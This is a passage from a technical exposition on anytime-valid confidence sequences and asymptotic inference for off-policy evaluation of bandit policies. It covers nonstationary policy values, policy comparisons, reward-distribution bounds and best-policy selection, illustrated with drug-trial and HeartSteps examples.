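A normal approximation also requires the logging policy to be stable in some sense. Guo and Xu (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits*, show how a standard algorithm can fail this requirement. They simulated LinUCB, a UCB algorithm that predicts rewards with a linear model, and added enough random choice to keep every action's probability at or above 0.01. The true mean rewards did not depend on the context, but the algorithm modeled them with a line through the origin. Its estimates affected which contexts each action was tried in, and those contexts affected the estimates. Over 2,500 runs of 10,000 rounds each, the algorithm settled into one of two patterns, depending on chance in the early rounds.

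Guo and Xu used the weighted data to estimate the slope of the best linear approximation to the rewards. The estimator converged to that slope, but its distribution was a mixture far from normal, even though no weight exceeded 100. Theorem 1 does not require the logging policy to stabilize, and it would remain valid with the same logger for a fixed policy value and rewards between 0 and 1.

To solve this, they design the logging policy for stability. They prove that normal approximations hold if each action's inverse probability converges after suitable scaling. Both bandit algorithms that ignore the context and contextual ones whose probabilities respond smoothly to estimated rewards can satisfy this condition. The minimum probability may fall like t^(−a) for any a below 1, while some recent asymptotic methods for policy values allow a only up to 1/2.

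Guo and Xu used data from a smooth policy of this kind to compare their intervals for policy values with those of two earlier asymptotic methods in five simulated environments. All three methods had coverage close to the nominal level. But when Guo and Xu estimated regression coefficients with an exploration rate that fell over time, their 95% intervals covered the true values slightly less than 95% of the time in two environments. They attribute this to slow convergence to the normal distribution, a risk that finite-sample methods avoid.

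Asymptotic methods can also estimate quantities other than policy values, and they don't require bounded rewards. In a simulation based on HeartSteps, a trial of phone prompts for physical activity, Guo and Xu estimated how a participant's accumulated burden of prompts changed the effect of sending another. Their 95% intervals covered the true value between 94.6% and 95.1% of the time under four logging policies. *Adaptive Off-Policy Inference for M-Estimators Under Model Misspecification* (2025) gives valid asymptotic confidence sets even when the logging policy never converges, which can happen when two actions are equally good.

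## Policy values that change, comparisons and reward distributions

The value of a policy can change while the log is growing, for example because a disease becomes resistant to a drug. The betting sequence of Theorem 1 cannot handle this, because it tests only constant candidate values. Waudby-Smith and colleagues simulated a policy value that changed abruptly at round 1,000. The betting interval was tight before the change, but afterwards it did not contain the average of the values so far.

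In the drug example, suppose the drug works for 60% of the first 1,000 patients and 30% of the next 1,000. A gambler stakes 0.05 against the candidate 0.45 for the first 1,000 patients and nothing after that. The log of the gambler's wealth typically reaches about 4.6, which is above log 20, so the candidate is excluded. The exclusion is correct at that point. After 2,000 patients, however, 0.45 is the true average, and it is still excluded because the gambler's wealth has not changed.

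Without further assumptions, no method can usefully bound the value in each round separately, since each round provides only one observation. Waudby-Smith and colleagues therefore bound the running average value,

v̄_t = (v_1 + … + v_t)/t,

where v_i is the expected reward under π in round i, given the past. They place no restriction on how the values change.

### Theorem 2: one stake, then an average over stakes

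The new wealth process uses the scaled pseudo-outcomes ξ = φ/(1 + k) from the closed-form bound, with k held constant. Against a candidate average v̄', a gambler with a fixed stake λ between 0 and 1 has wealth

exp[λS − ψ(λ)V], where S = Σξ − t v̄'/(1 + k) and V = Σ(ξ − ξ̂)².

Here ψ(λ) and ξ̂ are the same as in the closed-form bound. That bound allowed a different stake in each round, which gave some rounds more influence than others. With a constant stake, the policy values enter only through their sum. If v̄' equals the true running average in every round, the wealth is a supermartingale however the policy values change, so Ville's inequality applies.

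The empirical variance term V is the sum of squared errors from predicting each pseudo-outcome by the average of earlier ones. A change in the policy value makes these predictions worse, but this only widens the interval. In the drug example, a prediction off by 0.3 adds 0.09 to a variance of 2.64 per round.

The best single stake is roughly √(2 log(1/α)/V), so a stake that works well early on is too large later. Theorem 2 solves this with Robbins' method of mixtures, which divides the initial wealth among all stakes between 0 and 1. The total wealth is still a supermartingale, and most of it soon comes from the stakes that suit the current V. Waudby-Smith and colleagues divide the initial wealth according to a truncated gamma density, which gives an exact formula for the total. A numerical search then finds the lower limit, as in Theorem 1. The analyst sets the density's parameter ρ in advance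 to make the limit tightest near a chosen V.

The upper limit again comes from the mirrored game. But the analyst can no longer keep the highest lower limit found so far, because the running average may since have fallen below it.

### Proposition 3 and the cost of a moving target

Proposition 3 gives a formula that needs no numerical search. Its lower limit is

(1 + k) · [mean of ξ − (√(2.13ℓV + 1.76ℓ²) + 1.33ℓ)/t],

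with ℓ = 2 log(log V + 1) + log(1.65/α). If V is below 1, the formula uses 1, and a negative limit becomes 0. The printed statement squares the last ℓ, but the proof in the appendix gives the version shown here. The squared version is also valid, but wider.

The proof divides the experiment into periods in which V grows by a factor of e and uses one stake suited to each period. The periods receive shares of the error allowance proportional to 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. These numbers sum to about 1.645, which is why the constant is 1.65.

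The width of the intervals in Proposition 3 shrinks like √(V log log V)/t, which is the best possible rate by the law of the iterated logarithm. The width in Theorem 2 has log V in place of log log V, but its intervals were much tighter in the paper's simulations because Proposition 3 has larger constants.

For the drug example with a constant success rate of 0.6, k = 0 and 10,000 patients, V is about 26,400. At α = 0.05, ℓ is about 8.3. The table shows how far each one-sided lower limit lies below the estimate.

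| Method | Margin | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0.027 | Approximate, at one sample size fixed in advance |
| Theorem 2 with ρ near 4,000 | 0.045 | Exact, at every sample size |
| Proposition 3 | 0.070 | Exact, at every sample size |

The printed rule for choosing ρ is apparently on a different scale from the formula that uses ρ. Taken literally, the rule would give a ρ of about 0.017 and a margin of roughly 0.08.

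With Proposition 3, the analyst would need about 70,000 patients to reach the normal margin of 0.027. In return, the 95% guarantee holds even if the success rate drifts and the analyst checks after every patient and stops at any time.

### Comparing any two policies

Instead of splitting the error allowance between two confidence sequences, Waudby-Smith and colleagues bound the difference between two policies directly. The obvious statistic, w₁r − w₂r, can be far below zero when w₂ is large. They use

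θ = w₁r − [1 − w₂(1 − r)]

instead, where w₁ and w₂ are the two policies' importance weights. The bracket has mean v₂, because w₂(1 − r) has mean 1 − v₂, so θ has mean v₁ − v₂. Neither w₁r nor w₂(1 − r) can be negative, so θ is never below −1, however large the weights are.

Suppose the first policy always gives the drug, the second always gives the placebo, and the placebo works for 40% of patients. The logging policy gives the drug with probability 0.2, as before.

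| Outcome | Probability | w₁ | w₂ | θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug worked | 0.12 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Drug failed | 0.08 | 5 | 0 | −1 |
| Placebo worked | 0.32 | 0 | 1.25 | −1 |
| Placebo failed | 0.48 | 0 | 1.25 | 0.25 |

The mean of θ is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If the difference is constant, the gambler can test a candidate δ' by multiplying wealth by 1 + λ(θ − δ')/2, with λ between 0 and 1. Dividing by 2 keeps the wealth positive because θ − δ' is never below −2.

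If the second policy is the logging policy, w₂ is always 1 and θ becomes w₁r − r, the statistic used for gated deployment. θ can be a poor choice for comparing two similar policies that both differ from the logging policy. If the two policies are identical, θ equals w − 1, which varies even though the difference in their values is zero.

If the difference changes over time, Proposition 4 tests the hypothesis that the first policy has never been better on average so far. The test computes the wealth from Theorem 2 at a candidate difference of zero, using θ/2 as the pseudo-outcome and S = Σθ/2. (The printed variance term halves the squared errors instead of θ, apparently a misprint.) The anytime-valid p-value is the smaller of 1 and 1 divided by this wealth. If the hypothesis is true, the probability that the p-value ever falls to α or below is at most α.

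In the paper's simulation, the first policy was temporarily better several times, but its average advantage became positive only at round 2,037. The p-value fell below α shortly afterwards.

### Better on average, worse now

A policy can have the higher running average and still be the worse choice now. Suppose a new policy is better than the current one by 0.10 for 8,000 rounds and then worse by 0.05. Its average advantage is still 0.07 after 10,000 rounds and reaches zero only at round 24,000. Using the running average to decide deployment could therefore lead to choosing the new policy long after it became worse.

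In the HeartSteps trial, the effect of phone prompts declined over time. *The Price of Current-Effect Inference in Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits* (Sahu and Wells, 2026) estimates how prompts changed the logarithm of participants' step counts over the next half hour. The average effect over the six-week trial was 0.13, but a straight line fitted to the effect started at 0.51 and fell by 0.018 a day, reaching zero after about 27 days. Weekly comparisons also showed a decline.

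Sahu and Wells study how to estimate the current effect in bandits without contexts. They assume a known limit on how quickly mean rewards can change, so that recent data remain informative. Their algorithm, TRACE, divides the experiment into blocks and begins each one by trying every action equally often. For the rest of the block, it uses a standard bandit algorithm to earn reward. It computes intervals for the current effects from the trials at the start of the previous block and widens them to allow for change since then.

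No method can avoid this repeated sampling. Halving the interval width takes about four times as many trials of each action if effects are constant. If effects can change at a limited rate, it takes about eight times as many for sufficiently narrow intervals, because each set of trials also goes out of date sooner. Even if one action is always best, the algorithm must keep trying the others to measure how much worse they are.

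An analyst with a finished log cannot collect new data. Using only recent rounds can help, but the choice of window matters. In simulations based on HeartSteps, ordinary 95% intervals computed from the most recent day covered the current effect 94.6% of the time, but coverage fell to 86.1% with a 14-day window. The analyst also cannot safely relax the limit on change just because past rewards were stable. Sahu and Wells prove that when an algorithm rarely tries inferior actions, its data may be too sparse to rule out a recent change.

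### Bounds on the whole reward distribution

Two policies can have the same average reward but very different risks. One may help every patient a little, while the other helps some greatly and harms the rest. Theorem 3 bounds the entire distribution of rewards under π, assuming this distribution stays constant. The rewards no longer have to lie between 0 and 1.

The estimated probability that a reward is at most x is the sum of the weights for such rewards, divided by t. Theorem 3 gives a margin B_t(p) for every quantile level p. With probability at least 1 − α, the true p-quantile lies below the estimated quantile at level p + B_t(p) for every p and at all times. A mirrored bound limits the quantiles from below. The analyst can therefore look at the data before deciding whether to report the median, the worst 5% of outcomes or something else.

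The proof places a grid over the quantile levels and makes it finer as data accumulate. It divides the error allowance among the grid points and, as in Proposition 3, among successive periods. Because a cumulative probability never decreases as x rises, the bounds at neighbouring grid points also bound its values between them.

The margins can be large. Suppose the drug trial recorded a symptom score instead of success or failure. After 10,000 patients, with α = 0.05 for each side, the margin is about 0.11 at the median and 0.15 at the 5th percentile. The analyst could conclude that the true 5th percentile lies below the estimated 20th percentile, but would need about 100,000 patients to get a useful lower limit on it. An analyst who cares about only one threshold can avoid the wider margins that come with covering all quantiles by setting r = 1 for scores above the threshold and r = 0 otherwise,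 then bounding the policy value with the earlier methods.

In *Time-uniform confidence bands for the CDF under nonstationarity*, Mineiro and Howard (2023) bound the running average of a reward distribution that can change over time. They point out that allowing for this change is necessary when the way rewards depend on contexts and actions changes, but not when only the logging policy does. Their intervals are always valid but sometimes trivial. Some triviality is unavoidable because, if each reward can depend arbitrarily on the past, the estimated distribution may not converge to the true running average. Their method uses a grid chosen in advance, and the intervals widen when rewards are concentrated in a small part of the range.

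Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro (2026), in *Anytime Valid Confidence Bands for Distribution Functions*, let the data determine the grid. Each new reward splits the interval between its two nearest neighbours, and the bound at a threshold x widens only when that interval contains x. Only the order of the rewards matters, so measuring them in dollars or in log dollars gives the same bounds. For independent draws from a continuous distribution, the width shrinks at the rate √(log t/t), as in Theorem 3. But if every new reward falls into the interval around x, the bound at x is trivial.

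Their version for logged data also allows unbounded weights. Its lower limit on the probability of a bad outcome depends only on the squared weights of the bad outcomes, so it can be much tighter when those outcomes are rare. A safety guarantee needs the upper limit, which depends on the weights of all the better outcomes and is barely tighter. Hultberg and colleagues compared their bounds with those of Mineiro and Howard, but not with Theorem 3.

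### Choosing among many policies

An analyst can use one log to evaluate many policies, but 95% confidence in each interval does not give 95% confidence in all of them together. An analyst who reports only the most impressive results may select the intervals that happen to be wrong.

Waudby-Smith and colleagues propose controlling the false coverage rate, the expected share of reported intervals that miss their true values. They apply a procedure called e-BY when the analyst stops collecting data. If the analyst reports 2 of 10 policies and wants a false coverage rate of at most 10%, each interval must have an error level of 10% × 2/10 = 2%. The intervals all come from the same data and are strongly dependent. Confidence intervals in general would need a further correction for this dependence, but those built from a gambler's wealth do not. The paper sketches this extension but does not test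 it.

Molitor instead asks which of m policies is best. The method gives each policy a two-sided confidence sequence from Proposition 3 with error level α/m. A policy remains a candidate as long as its upper limit is at least as high as every policy's lower limit. With probability at least 1 − α, the set of candidates contains every optimal policy at all times.

If all the intervals are correct, no lower limit exceeds the best policy's value, and the best policy's upper limit is at least that value. The best policy therefore always passes the test. When only one candidate remains, the analyst can stop and select it.

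Adding policies widens the margin only slightly. In the drug example, the two-sided margin after 10,000 patients rises from about 0.072 for one policy to 0.080 for eight with similar variance. The gap between the best two policies matters much more, because halving it roughly quadruples the number of rounds needed. Molitor uses the printed form of Proposition 3 with ℓ squared, so the intervals are somewhat wider than necessary.

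In simulations with ten policies, Molitor compared this method with a fixed-size experiment just large enough to identify the best policy 90% of the time, given an assumed gap between the best two. When the true gap was 25% larger than assumed, the sequential method used about 20% less data on average. When it was two to three times larger, the saving was 60% to 80%. The size of the fixed experiment was calculated with the intervals of Waudby-Smith and colleagues. Narrower normal intervals would have made that experiment smaller and so reduced the savings.

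Molitor also reanalysed an adaptive experiment on reducing the spread of misinformation among 15,292 social media users in Kenya and Nigeria. Each of the eight candidate policies assigned a single treatment to all users.

| Policy | Eliminated after about |
|---|---|
| Video training | 1,000 users |
| AfricaCheck tips | 1,000 users |
| Emotion suppression | 4,000 users |
| Deliberation nudge | 11,000 users |
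| No intervention (control) | 13,000 users |
| Accuracy nudge, pledge, Facebook tips | Never |

The original study found the accuracy nudge and the Facebook tips most effective. The sequential method could not show which of these two was better or rule out the pledge as the best, but it identified the two weakest interventions before a tenth of the data had arrived.

Molitor assumes that policy values are constant and notes that the assumption may fail if a treatment loses its novelty or users tire of it. But Proposition 3 covers running averages, so the same rule would keep the policy with the best average so far, as long as eliminated policies can return when their intervals overlap again.
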